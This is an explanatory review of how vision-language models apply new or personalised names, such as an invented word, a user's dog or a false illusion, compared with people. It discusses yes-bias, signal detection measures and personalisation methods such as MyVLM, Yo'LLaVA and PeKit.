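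Tür and colleagues also recalculated the correlations after leaving out one kind of change at a time, so each figure describes the six kinds that remained. Idefics-3's lowest value was 0.688. In the text, they attribute this value to leaving out background, but their table lists it under texture and gives 0.723 for background. The correlation for texture alone was 0.351. Leaving out part removal lowered the correlation for every model except Idefics-3, most of all for Molmo-2, from 0.771 to 0.694, so a good part of the agreement comes from people and models both marking down objects with missing parts.

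Averaging over many pictures helps the correlations too, and the correlation over individual pictures would probably be lower.

### A rating is not a stopping point

The cut at 4 in the example above was arbitrary. Someone who answers 4 may be unsure, or may think the word fits in some respects but not others. Another person may call something a blomwich only when they would answer 6. NVRD measures how far people and models agree, on average, that a word could apply, not the level at which any one person or model stops using it.

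The released files include the individual answers of the 30 participants, but each person rated only a tenth of the pairs. If the pairs were assigned at random, a participant saw on average fewer than one of the eight levels in any given sequence (0.1 × 8 = 0.8). We might learn from these answers that one participant was generally stricter than another, but not when either of them would have stopped calling the retriever by its new name. Finding that out would require the same person to see the whole sequence and answer yes or no at each step.

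Some studies of word learning ask for yes-or-no judgements. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (Vera, 2026) reanalysed experiments from 2018 in which 520 adults saw one or three examples of a new word. They then picked, from 24 images, everything else the word could name, so each person accepted or rejected every image. Vera also gave the same images to simple artificial learners, and two of them accepted equal numbers of the related images but not the same ones.

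Two models with an average of 5 at level 10 could differ in the same way. One might accept objects that have lost their legs and reject those that have lost their heads, and the other might do the reverse. The averages in NVRD support the claim that models are more permissive than people about damaged objects, but they are much weaker evidence about which features matter to the concept behind any one word.

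### The chair and the coral dome

People and models differed most clearly in how the kind of object affected their ratings. By the last level, people rated fully novel objects about two points lower than known ones, while the models rated all kinds nearly the same. The correlations can't show this difference because each of the 56 averages mixes known, composed and novel objects. For example, if people rated known objects 4.5 and novel ones 2.5, and a model rated both 3.5, then with equal numbers of each kind, both averages would be 3.5.

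A difference of two points is unlikely to be due to chance. With 800 pairs spread evenly over eight levels and four kinds of object, each kind had about 25 pairs at the last level. Even if the average ratings of those pairs had a standard deviation of 2, which is large on a seven-point scale, the standard error of the difference would be 2 × √(2/25), or about 0.57, and the observed difference is three and a half times that.

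A more serious worry is that the image generators may have changed the novel objects more than the familiar ones. But the models rated the same pictures, and they respond to larger changes. If the novel objects had changed much more, the models' ratings for them should also have dropped at least somewhat.

The squeezed scale also explains this result poorly. A model that halved every human difference would still rate novel objects about a point lower than known ones at the last level, and the models' nearly flat ratings suggest a smaller difference. The difference between known and novel objects is therefore better evidence than the overall gap is that people and models judge the pictures differently. If the models rate every kind of object about the same and people rate novel ones two points lower, the models exceed people by two points more on novel objects than on known ones, so most of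 the overgeneralisation may involve objects that nobody had a name for.

A simple reading of the human results is that people translate the new name into one they already know. Someone who sees a chair with the caption "blomwich" may think "so that's their word for a chair", and then judge each picture by whether it still shows a chair. They have seen chairs with broken legs, no back or missing arms that people still called chairs. Their high ratings would then reflect what they had learned long before the experiment about how damaged a chair can be and still be called one. In contrast, people have only one picture of the coral dome and don't know which of its features matter, so they might well think that losing a leg makes it something else.

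On this reading, people apply a new word more broadly when it names a known object because they treat it as a synonym for the word they already know. The ratings for known objects would then not measure how people extend a word they have just learned, and only the ratings for novel objects would test that cleanly.

The models could also translate, because they evidently recognised the known objects. In the naming task they often preferred "chair" to "blomwich". But this knowledge had little effect on their ratings. They may have rated mainly how similar the two pictures looked, or they may have agreed as readily about an unfamiliar object as about a familiar one.

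An experimenter could test the translation reading by showing a second group of people the same pictures and asking whether both objects could be called by their ordinary name, such as "chair". If the ratings for known objects matched those for "blomwich", translation would be a good explanation. The experimenter could also show a wooden chair beside a plastic garden chair and ask whether both could be called "blomwich". People who had translated the word as "chair" should say yes at once, while those who took it as a name for that design should hesitate.

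The existing ratings of the composed objects provide a check. A feathered lion is easy to translate as "lion", so people's ratings for it should hold up about as well as those for known objects. Neither "boar" nor "toaster" is a good name for a merger of the two, so its ratings should fall more like those of the coral dome.

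## A wide concept or a habit of agreeing

The models' high ratings in NVRD could come from a wide concept or from a habit of agreeing. To tell which, we need cases where the two explanations predict different answers, such as a pair of objects that have nothing in common. If the blomwich is a chair, even a very wide concept of it shouldn't include a humpback whale.

### Pairs of unrelated objects

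Tür and colleagues ran this check on Qwen2-VL. They gave it the usual rating question with 1,000 random pairs in which the two pictures showed entirely different objects. The model's most common answer was 3 ("somewhat disagree"), but in 30% of cases its answer was 6 ("agree"), mostly when the second object was fully novel.

The researchers say that any person would answer 1 or 2. They didn't show people these 1,000 pairs, but the attention checks in the human study also used unrelated pictures, and all 150 answers were 1 or 2. Those checks may have been unusually easy, but that could hardly explain the whole difference between 0% and 30%.

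Qwen2-VL therefore seems to accept some pairs regardless of resemblance. If it gives a 6 to three in ten unrelated pairs, the same tendency probably explains some of its high ratings for a retriever without legs.

But the model doesn't rate every pair highly. It usually gave unrelated pairs a 3, which is still a rejection, though a milder one than people gave. If it had ignored the pictures, it would usually have rated these pairs as high as recoloured objects, which most models rated close to 7.

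A general habit of agreeing also wouldn't explain why most of the 6s went to novel objects. Perhaps the model rejects "blomwich" for a whale because it already has a name for whales, but accepts it for the coral dome because it has no name for that. This would fit the naming task, where the models used invented words most often for novel objects. Or the novel objects may look alike to the model, since the researchers composed them all from the same lists of shapes, materials and colours. This similarity could only matter when both objects are novel, so comparing those pairs with pairs of a known and a novel object would help decide between the two explanations.

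Tür and colleagues didn't run the check on the other four models, but they also used CLIP to measure how similar each altered picture was to its base image, which gives indirect evidence about two of the four. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average rating, expressed as a percentage, rose from 40% at a similarity of 0.6 to 90% at 1.0, so it depended heavily on resemblance. Molmo-2's rose by only 2%, but Molmo-2 was also the strictest of the five models about colour. Its ratings do respond to the pictures, though not in a way that follows CLIP's measure, so the small rise doesn't show that it agrees regardless of the picture.

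### Separating leniency from discrimination

A person or model that wrongly says yes may be bad at telling true cases from false ones, or may tell them apart well but say yes too readily. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, distinguishes these two causes using H, the share of true instances that the person or model accepts, and F, the share it accepts of the items that people reject.

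The theory assumes that each picture provides some amount of evidence for the label. The amounts for true and false instances follow two bell curves of equal width, and the answer is yes whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, in standard deviations. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.95) is about 1.64. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the two curves, so a higher value means better discrimination. The criterion c gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them, and a negative value means a leaning towards yes.

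Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 10% | 2.93 | −0.18 |
| Model | 99% | 45% | 2.45 | −1.10 |

The model accepts four and a half times as many wrong pictures as people do, but it is only slightly worse at telling right pictures from wrong ones. If it kept its own sensitivity but used people's criterion, it would accept about 15% of the wrong pictures. Leniency therefore accounts for about 30 points of the 35-point difference in F.

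That doesn't necessarily mean the model has a habit of agreeing. If the evidence for "blomwich" is resemblance to the base image, the threshold is the boundary of the concept, and a model with a wider concept has a lower threshold. So c measures how lenient a model is, but we have to compare c across questions to find out why. A wide concept of one word affects only that word, while a habit of agreeing should also appear with unrelated objects, other words and questions whose correct answer is no.

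The averages that Tür and colleagues report aren't enough to calculate d′ and c, which requires each participant's and each model's rating of every pair. With those ratings, an experimenter could pick out the pairs that people clearly accepted, say with ratings of 5 or more, and those they clearly rejected, with ratings of 3 or less. H would be the share of accepted pairs that the model rated at least 5, and F the share of rejected pairs that it rated at least 5. To get comparable figures for people, the experimenter should use two of the three participants' ratings to sort each pair into a group and the third participant's rating to calculate H and F. Using all three ratings for both steps would give people a perfect score by definition.

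The experimenter should also repeat the calculation with every other cut-off for the model's ratings. If the model merely compresses its ratings into the upper half of the scale, a higher cut-off should bring its H and F close to people's. That would suggest that the model distinguishes the pictures about as well as people do, and that the apparent overgeneralisation comes from how it uses the rating scale.

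### Accepting a word and using it

If a model's ratings mostly reflected a habit of agreeing, we would expect them to have little to do with how it uses the word elsewhere. That seems to fit GPT-4o mini, whose ratings and naming have a rank correlation of only 0.29, but not Gemini, whose correlation is 0.86.

But a model can accept a name and still not produce it, because it may use a more familiar word when it names things freely. For example, GPT-4o mini may accept "blomwich" for the chair and still call it a chair.

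The probability task is a better comparison because the new word doesn't have to be the model's top choice. Qwen2-VL's ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with the word's probability, so although it gave many unrelated objects a 6, it rated altered objects largely in line with how well the word fitted. The correlation was 0.40 for Molmo-2 and 0.23 for Idefics-3. Idefics-3's naming was also almost unrelated to the word's probability (0.07), so it is doubtful that a single concept boundary explains all three of its results.

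None of this rules out a yes-bias, even for Gemini, because a rank correlation stays the same if a model adds a point to every rating.

### Yes-bias in vision-language models

Researchers noticed early on that VLMs say yes too often. *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) introduced POPE, which tests whether models report objects that aren't in the picture, an error called object hallucination. It uses questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?", and the correct answer is yes for exactly half of them. Two early models, mPLUG-Owl and LLaVA, said yes to 96% and 95% of the questions, even when the researchers picked the absent objects at random. mPLUG-Owl's accuracy and its success with objects that were present imply that it said yes for about 93% of the absent ones.

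POPE also has two harder versions. In one, the questions are about absent objects that are common across the whole image collection. In the other, they are about absent objects that most often appear alongside the objects in the picture, such as a couch missing from a living room.

By the time of LLaVA-1.5, later in 2023, the bias had nearly disappeared on the easiest version. Chan, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes*, found that its 7B version said yes to 49.7% of the questions when the absent objects were random, and to 57.9% when they were likely companions. On other tests with pairs of similar questions, the same model's answers ranged from a slight leaning towards no to almost constant agreement:

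| Test | What the questions are about | Correct answer is yes | Model says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME | Mostly general content, such as the type of scene or artwork | 50% | 42% |
| BEAF | Objects that an editor has removed from the picture | 34% | 45% |
| NaturalBench | The same text with two slightly different images | 50% | 86% |
| HallusionBench | A mixture, including optical illusions and reasoning | 42% | 90% |
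| SugarCrepe | Two slightly different captions for the same image | 50% | 92% |
| Winoground | Captions with the same words in a different order | 50% | 95% |

So a model's yes-bias can vary. Chan and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.5 relies on a coarse impression of the image and text, and says yes by default when that impression isn't enough to answer the question. Optical illusions may be a similar case. According to *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer* (2026), VLMs tend to report an illusion even after someone has altered the picture to remove it.

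If this also holds for ratings, the choice between a wide concept and a habit of agreeing is less clear-cut than it seemed. A model might miss the significance of a retriever's lost leg because the dog still looks roughly the same, and then agree by default, so its answer would result from both poor discrimination and leniency.

Chan and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by changing the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each part of the input influences its processing. In the last quarter of the language model's layers, they moved the weight on everything before the image in the prompt to the image and the question. On NaturalBench, this lowered the share of yes answers from 86% to 67% and raised accuracy from 60% to 66%. They think the change gave the model better access to fine detail.

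With equally many yes and no questions, the reported figures imply that H fell from 96% to 83% and F from 75% to 51%. On the usual signal detection assumptions, d′ fell from 1.05 to 0.93 and c rose from −1.21 to −0.48. The model became more accurate because it said yes less often, and it didn't get better at telling the two kinds of question apart. The same change had almost no effect on Qwen2-VL, so a tendency to say yes probably doesn't explain that model's answers about unrelated objects.

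Training can also shift the balance between "yes" and "no" answers. *VaPR* (2025) reports that fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL all favoured "yes" on NaturalBench, but that its own models, trained to prefer better answers over worse ones, answered "no" more often than "yes". Training on positive examples alone could push a model towards "yes".

Newer models are still biased on a task more like NVRD's. In *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 18 open VLMs, including Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4, pairs of photographs of animals such as zebras or whale sharks, and asked whether both photographs showed the same individual. Half of the 15,000 pairs matched. The researchers calculated d′ and c for each model, and 17 of the 18 were biased towards yes. On random pairs, Qwen2.5-VL 7B had a d′ of 0.44 and a c of −1.34, meaning it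 answered yes to about 94% of the matching pairs and 87% of the others. LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna answered yes every time.

The researchers then made the task misleading by using pairs of different animals that looked alike and pairs of photographs of the same animal that looked different. Most models became even more biased towards yes, and d′ fell below zero for 17 of the 18, meaning they accepted look-alikes more often than true matches. A model that only had a habit of agreeing would have a d′ of zero, as LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna did, so the other models must also have been responding to resemblance. Molmo-2's d′ was 1.82 on easy pairs, where appearance and identity agree, and −0.41 on the misleading ones, which is further evidence that it doesn't simply accept every pair.

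Rayeed and colleagues didn't test people on this task, and people might also say yes to look-alikes. They worded the question only one way, so they can't tell how much of the bias comes from the wording.

*Do Vision-Language Models Understand Visual Persuasiveness?* (Park and Kim, 2025) does compare models with human judgements. It uses 562 image-message pairs for which four people agreed that the image supported the message either very persuasively or hardly at all. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL classified each pair as "high" or "low". The models recognised nearly all the persuasive images but also labelled too many of the unpersuasive ones "high". This leniency can't depend only on the word "yes", because the models answered "high" instead.

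GPT-5 was also selective in what it accepted. Among the images that people found unpersuasive, the odds that it would call one persuasive were about 2.2 times as high if the image contained an object mentioned in the message. Park and Kim conclude that the models treat a relevant cue as sufficient evidence. Similarly, a model might accept a damaged blomwich because the remaining parts are right, and give too little weight to the missing ones.

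### Reversing the question and comparing two pictures

One way to detect a habit of agreeing is to ask the opposite question too. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes how Cheung, Maier and Lieder did this with language models in 2025. They asked each model whether it approved of a course of action and, separately, whether it opposed that action. Far too often, the models answered yes to both or no to both, which can't be a consistent judgement.

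A yes-or-no answer combines the verdict, the word "yes" or "no", and the position of that option in the question. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* separates these three in 1.35 million trials on ten models and twenty moral dilemmas. The form of the question affected many models in different ways, and the largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the surface form. The tests used only text, so they don't measure how large the effect would be with pictures, but the same method would work for NVRD.

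For example, an experimenter could ask for a rating r of the original statement and a rating r′ of the statement that it would be wrong to call both objects "blomwich". If a habit of agreeing raises both ratings by the same amount, then

judgement = (r + 8 − r′) / 2

leaning towards agreement = (r + r′ − 8) / 2

A model that rates the original statement 6 and the reversed one 2 has a judgement of 6 and no leaning towards agreement. One that rates them 6 and 5 has a judgement of 4.5, so 1.5 points of its original rating came from agreeing. A model that misunderstands the reversed statement would also look biased. The two statements aren't exact opposites either, because a name can be possible but slightly wrong. People should answer both versions too.

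The other option is to have the model choose between two answers, A or B, as in some NaturalBench questions. LLaVA-1.5 got both questions in a pair right 39% of the time with A/B questions, against 22% with yes-or-no questions. The change to its attention raised the yes-or-no figure to 35% but the A/B figure only to 41%, which suggests that the yes-or-no format was part of the problem. But Chan and colleagues didn't ask the same questions in both formats, so the A/B ones may have been easier.

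For NVRD, the model could see the base image and two altered objects, one that people accept and one that they reject, and choose the better blomwich, so that it could not say yes to both. Under the assumptions of signal detection theory, the share of correct choices is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts a z-value into a proportion. The people in the invented example would be right 98% of the time and the model 96%, although the model wrongly accepted 45% of the bad pictures when it saw them one at a time. Each pair should appear in both orders, in case the model prefers the first or the second picture.

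A test like this would show whether a model can pick the better blomwich from two damaged objects, but not where it stops using the word. It could choose correctly every time and still call both objects blomwiches. To find that boundary, we still have to show it one altered object at a time and allow "no" as an answer.

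## Names taught for one person's dog or mug

A personalised VLM learns from a handful of photos that a name belongs to one particular thing, such as a user's dog, Bo. *ReCoG* (2026) notes that general models can recognise a "dog" but don't naturally recognise the user's own dog. Developers usually test personalised VLMs one picture at a time and allow "no" as an answer.

"Bo" names one dog, so a photo of another Shiba Inu isn't a borderline case, however alike the two dogs look. "Blomwich" is different because its boundary depends on how people use the word. In these tests, the owner determines the correct answer because she knows which dog is hers, and no sample of people rated the pictures.

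There is a right answer, but the picture may not be enough to determine it. Two mugs from the same factory can look identical, and the owner may know hers only because it was on her desk. The tests also have no human baseline, so they can show that a model gives a name to the wrong thing, but not that it does so more readily than people would. A stranger who had seen the same few photos might also mistake the other Shiba Inu for Bo.

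### A detector in front of the model

Alaluf, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *MyVLM*, left the VLM's own weights unchanged and gave it a separate detector for each name. For an object, the detector starts from x, the list of numbers with which a version of CLIP summarises the whole picture, and in effect calculates

p = σ(w · x + b)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If p is above 0.5, the detector reports the object. The researchers set w and b by training on four photos of the object and 150 internet photos of similar things, so a detector for one dog learns from pictures of other dogs. For people, they used an existing face recogniser.

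When a detector finds its object, MyVLM adds an extra learned vector to the image features passed to the language model. To learn this vector, the researchers captioned a few photos using the name, then adjusted the vector until the VLM produced those captions. If the detector finds nothing, MyVLM leaves the vector out and the VLM describes the picture in ordinary words. The detector therefore determines which pictures get the name, and the language model only fits the name into a sentence.

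The researchers trained a detector because CLIP's similarity scores weren't good enough alone. The five pictures closest to a photo of one espresso cup had similarities of 0.58 to 0.65, while the five closest to a photo of a small figurine had 0.74 to 0.80, so no single cut-off would suit both names. The closest pictures also often showed the wrong object.

In Alaluf and colleagues' test, the detectors accepted 226 of 234 pictures of the right object (96.6%) and rejected 90.9% of 105,328 other pictures. The paper calls the 90.9% precision, but precision normally means the share of acceptances that are correct. The detectors wrongly accepted 9,604 pictures, so only 2.3% of their acceptances were correct. This figure is especially low because the test had 450 wrong pictures for every right one, but most photos on a person's phone wouldn't show the object either.

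### Sixteen tokens that describe one dog

*Yo'LLaVA* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead adds the name to the language model's vocabulary. It uses one new token for the name and 16 more that have no meaning at first. Every prompt begins with a sentence saying that Bo "is" those 16 tokens. Training adjusts only the embeddings of the 17 tokens and the output weights that let the model produce the name. The 16 tokens come to describe Bo in a way that ordinary words might not.

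The training consists largely of questions about whether Bo is in a photo. If the only photos are five of Bo, the right answer is always yes, and training minimises

loss = −[log P(yes | photo 1) + … + log P(yes | photo 5)]

The loss depends only on these five photos and is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 1 for each. Tokens that make the model answer yes to every question about Bo can therefore give as low a loss as tokens that describe the dog. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a model trained this way can learn to answer yes whatever the photo shows. The untrained LLaVA answered "no" to every such question, so this is not the yes-bias that many VLMs have before such training.

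The researchers therefore added about 100 random internet pictures for which the right answer was no. These teach the model something about the object, but not enough to tell it from similar objects. If the object is a yellow plush dog, the model can rule out random pictures just by checking for a yellow stuffed animal, and may then accept every yellow stuffed animal. So the researchers also added about 100 hard negatives, the pictures in a large image collection that CLIP rated most similar to the training photos.

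An example with invented numbers shows what each kind of negative does. Suppose a model accepts a picture if its similarity to the plush dog is above some cut-off:

| Pictures | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Training photos of the plush dog | 0.80 to 0.95 |
| Random pictures | 0.05 to 0.30 |
| Hard negatives | 0.60 to 0.74 |

With random negatives only, any cut-off between 0.30 and 0.80 fits the training pictures perfectly. The midpoint, 0.55, would accept another yellow toy with a similarity of 0.65. Hard negatives narrow the range to between 0.74 and 0.80, and a cut-off of 0.77 rejects that toy. But it also rejects a photo of the right toy half under a blanket, which has a similarity of 0.70.

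A model can partly avoid this trade-off by changing how it measures similarity. If it learns that the plush dog has a crooked ear, it can rate look-alikes as less similar to the right toy and reject more of them without missing the toy itself more often. So hard negatives can make a model stricter, better at telling things apart, or both.

Adding them raised Nguyen and colleagues' balanced accuracy from 0.754 to 0.914. This measure averages the success rates on pictures with and without the subject, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from strictness and how much from better discrimination.

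It also hides a large difference between Yo'LLaVA and GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that saw five photos of the subject in its prompt:

| | Right when the subject is present | Right when it is absent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yo'LLaVA | 94.9% | 89.8% | 0.924 |
| GPT-4V with five photos | 85.1% | 99.8% | 0.925 |

In signal detection terms, GPT-4V was better than Yo'LLaVA at telling the pictures apart (d′ of about 3.9 against 2.9) but more biased towards answering "no" (c of 0.9 against −0.2). GPT-4V had been given no negative examples of the name, so learning a name from positive examples alone doesn't always bias a model towards "yes". The risk of that bias is greatest when training adjusts the model's weights to fit answers that are all "yes".

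This was an easy test, though, because the negatives for each of the 40 subjects were photos of the other 39. For a plush toy, they included people and landmarks. Alaluf and colleagues gave GPT-4V harder pictures. After seeing one photo of a cup with its name, the model applied the name to other cups that would fit a similar description. The paper shows only a few examples, so we can't estimate how often this happens.

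### Other objects, empty rooms and look-alikes

Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2025), in *Personalization Toolkit*, compared both methods with their own, PeKit, which needs no training for each new name. PeKit cuts the object out of each reference photo and stores an average of its visual features from an image encoder called DINOv2. In a new picture, it finds candidate objects, calculates the same average for each and compares it with the stored ones. If the highest similarity is above 0.75, PeKit draws a coloured box around that object and gives the VLM the object's name.

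The test uses frames from video clips of 14 people, animals and things, including a puppy, a work chair and a car. Each name comes with five reference frames, in which the object may be distant, poorly lit or partly hidden. There are four sets of test pictures, and the last three columns give the percentage of correct answers:

| What the picture shows | Pictures | MyVLM | Yo'LLaVA | PeKit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
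| The named object | 2,257 | 88.1 | 87.1 | 69.0 |
| One of the other 13 objects ("other") | 29,341 | 14.6 | 84.4 | 99.9 |
| A frame from the object's own clips, without the object ("hard") | 631 | 4.7 | 61.9 | 96.0 |
| An AI-made look-alike ("fake") | 140 | 54.2 | 61.4 | 59.3 |

(The paper's text gives 84.8 rather than 84.4 for Yo'LLaVA on other objects.)

The second set is less varied than its size suggests. It uses each of the first set's 2,257 frames 13 times, once for every name that doesn't apply to the frame. The researchers took every tenth frame of the clips, so many pictures must be nearly identical, and 651 of the 2,257 show the same car.

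MyVLM did very badly. It accepted 85% of the frames showing other objects and 95% of those without the object, but only 88% of those with it. Training on positives alone can't be the reason if Seifi and colleagues trained the detectors in the original way, with 150 similar objects as negatives. But then the positives would have been video frames and the negatives internet photos, and a detector that uses the whole picture could tell them apart by the room or the look of the video. This would explain why MyVLM rejected the AI-made look-alikes more often than real frames of something else. Seifi and colleagues also think it relied on the scene more than on the object. If so, the detector learned the surroundings along with the object, which is a different error from accepting too wide a range of similar objects.

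The "hard" pictures test whether a method has learned the background. They don't show anything similar to the object, so they aren't hard negatives in the usual sense. PeKit does well on them partly because it cuts the background away. It has no such advantage on the "fake" set, which contains the look-alikes. It accepted 41% of the look-alikes and 69% of the true pictures, a d′ of 0.7, compared with 1.4 for Yo'LLaVA. With 140 pictures, each percentage has a standard error of about four points, and the style of AI-made pictures may help methods that use the whole image. Still, these results provide no evidence that PeKit is better than the other methods at telling a look-alike from the real object.

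Seifi and colleagues give PeKit an overall score of 82.8, against 67.3 for Yo'LLaVA. Each score is the average of the precision and the four percentages in the table. Three of those percentages measure how often a method rejects wrong pictures, so the score favours a strict method. If the true pictures counted for half and the three negative sets together for the other half, Yo'LLaVA would score 78.2 and PeKit 77.0. I wouldn't read much into a difference of about one point, but PeKit's clear lead depends on how much weight missed objects get.

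PeKit missed 31% of the true pictures. The researchers had chosen its cut-off of 0.75 on the photos from the Yo'LLaVA study, where it found 91% of the true instances, and that cut-off was evidently too strict for video frames. Misses add up when a question involves two names. In pictures of a person with one of their belongings, PeKit found both only 45% of the time, close to the 48% we would expect if it found each one independently 69% of the time.

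How strict a method should be depends on its use. Seifi and colleagues give the example of someone who asks an assistant to find their keys. A strict assistant may find nothing, while a lenient one may show several sets of keys and let the owner pick. The lenient one is more useful here, but it would be a nuisance in a photo album, where it could label strangers with the owner's name.

### "My bird" and other birds

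The same error occurs in segmentation, where a model labels each region of a picture. In *Personalized OVSS*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) taught segmentation models the label "my bird" from up to five pictures with the bird outlined. They started from the numbers that represent the ordinary name and adjusted them to fit the outlined birds, a method called prompt tuning. The tuned model found more of the right birds but also labelled other birds "my bird".

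Here, precision is the share of the area labelled "my bird" that really belongs to the right bird, and recall is the share of the right bird's area that gets the label:

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary species name, no tuning | 92.25% | 72.95% |
| Prompt tuning | 74.75% | 91.04% |
| Prompt tuning with a negative mask | 80.07% | 90.17% |
| The full method | 84.51% | 89.07% |

To fix this, the model also learns a "negative mask", which covers everything in the training pictures except the marked bird. This provides negative examples without the need for more pictures. The full method also mixes visual features of the bird into the learned label. Used alone, these features lowered precision to 70.06%, because they strengthened the label without limiting it.

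Compared with prompt tuning alone, the full method raised precision by almost ten points and lowered recall by two, so it missed only slightly more birds with this model and dataset. But precision was still lower than before any tuning.

In this test, "my bird" means any bird of one species, such as the black-footed albatross, so the right answers come from species labels rather than from an owner. Park and colleagues show pictures in which their method picks out one dog of two, but the percentages don't measure how well it recognises individuals.

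### Where the negatives come from

Good negatives take work to collect, and *MMPB* (2025) points out that methods like Yo'LLaVA need large sets of them for each new name. A user may be willing to photograph their own mug five times but probably won't photograph a hundred similar mugs that belong to other people.

*MC-LLaVA* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this work by teaching several names together, so that photos of each subject serve as negatives for the others. With m names and n photos of each, this gives m × (m − 1) × n negatives, or 120 for four film characters with ten photos each. It also starts the new tokens from visual features of the subject rather than from random numbers. In the same paper, removing the high-quality negatives from a version of Yo'LLaVA lowered its recognition score from 0.737 to 0.695, a much smaller drop than the original Yo'LLaVA study would suggest.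 The figures aren't directly comparable, because the two studies used different pictures and this version had to handle several names at once.

An and colleagues also built a small test from five sets of subjects that look very alike. PeKit and another retrieval method did much worse on it than usual, and MC-LLaVA did better than both. The researchers had to rebuild PeKit because its code wasn't public, and they too were comparing their own method, MC-LLaVA, with rivals. But PeKit also did poorly on the AI-made look-alikes in its own paper, which makes the finding more believable.

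Hard negatives can also be photographs of the specific objects that might cause confusion. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) describes teaching Yo'LLaVA-style tokens to the VLM inside a robot system this way, using more than ten views of each distractor that appeared in the tests. This makes sense for a robot in one kitchen, where the other cups are always the same. But a model trained on every wrong cup in the test may have learned to reject only those cups, and the robot could still bring its owner a similar one that a visitor left on the table.

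## Familiar pictures altered so that the usual answer is wrong

A personalised model learns the name "Bo" from a few photos, but it learned "dog", "duck" and "illusion" in pretraining, from more pictures and texts than anyone could check. Experimenters test how broadly a model applies these pretrained labels by taking a picture it should recognise, changing it so that the usual answer is wrong, and seeing whether the model's answer changes too.

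A wrong answer can reflect either of two errors. One is applying a label too widely, as when a model labels a plain drawing of a duck as the duck-rabbit, a famous drawing in which people can see either animal. The other is getting a detail wrong when the label is right, as when a model answers that a five-legged dog has the usual four legs. Only the first error is overgeneralisation, but both could come from recall, if the model matches the picture to something familiar and gives the answer that normally goes with it.

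Some wrong answers can be explained in two ways. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. If the picture is altered so that one line is longer and a model still labels them equal, it may have misidentified the picture as the original illusion, or it may have recognised only the arrowheads and treated any lines with them as equal.

### Illusions with nothing illusory about them

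In *The Illusion-Illusion*, Ullman (2024) took ten classic illusions and drew a version of each in which the effect is really there. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because one has large neighbours and the other small ones. In Ullman's version, the circles differ in size. His version of the grid illusion, in which grey blobs seem to appear where white lines cross, has real grey blobs. The duck-rabbit became an ordinary duck. For nine of the ten he also drew a simple control, to check that a model could answer the question at all.

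Ullman showed eight models the pictures, each with a short question such as "Which is bigger, the blue circle or the red circle?", and scored each answer 1 if it matched what a person would say and 0 otherwise. For a genuine illusion, a model got 1 if its answer reported the false impression or identified the picture as an illusion. For a false illusion or a control, it got 1 only for describing the picture correctly. So "they look different but are the same size" scores 1 for the genuine Ebbinghaus picture and 0 for the false one.

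A model can get points this way without using the picture. If it always answers that the blue line is longer, it scores 1 on all three versions of the Müller-Lyer picture, and if it always answers that the red line is longer, it scores 0. Over many pictures, such fixed answers average about one half. Ullman therefore gives little weight to the mixed results of five of the models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL.

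The other three, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini, recognised the genuine illusions but also reported most of the false ones as illusions. When Ullman put "In the following visual illusion" before the question, that rose to all or nearly all of the false ones. The added words were untrue, which weakens this second result as evidence. A person told that a picture is an illusion has good reason to distrust their eyes, and might also call two unequal lines equal.

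The three models also described some of the controls as illusions. This fits the idea that they see illusions where there are none, but it also means that the controls don't test perception alone. If a model says that two plainly different blocks are equally bright, we can't tell whether it took the picture for an illusion or couldn't see the difference.

Ullman didn't test any people. He gave them a perfect score by definition, which is surely close to the truth for the duck. But he concedes that someone who knows the checker-shadow illusion, in which two equally bright squares look different, might glance at the false version and say that the squares match. The test was also small, with ten pictures in a set, so each picture changes the score by ten percentage points.

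### The same fakes shown to people

Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, tested people. Their final set has 28 genuine illusions, 28 fake ones and 56 controls without the pattern that causes the illusion. Each picture comes with two multiple-choice questions, one about how the figures appear and one about how they actually are. For a genuine Ebbinghaus picture, the correct answers might be that the left circle appears bigger and that the circles are the same size. In the fake version, the left circle really is bigger, so "left" is the correct answer to both questions.

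The 52 participants answered both questions for a sample of the pictures, with the same instructions as the models. The table gives the share of pictures for which both answers were right, without any examples in the models' prompts:

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine illusions | 75.0% | 60.7% | 62.5% |
| Fake illusions | 14.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Fakes without the illusion pattern | 52.4% | 11.8% | 100% |

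In the last two rows, each model's figures cover only the pictures whose genuine version it had got right, 21 for GPT-4o and 17 for Claude 3.5. The human figures are based on the most common answer to each question, so 100% means that the most common answer was always right, though some people may have answered differently.

GPT-4o's answers on the fake illusions suggest that it was reciting the textbook explanation of an illusion, even when the explanation didn't fit the picture. For 17 of its 21 fakes, it was right about which figure appeared bigger, longer or brighter but wrong about which one actually was. Its answers on the genuine illusions alone make it seem to understand illusions better than people do.

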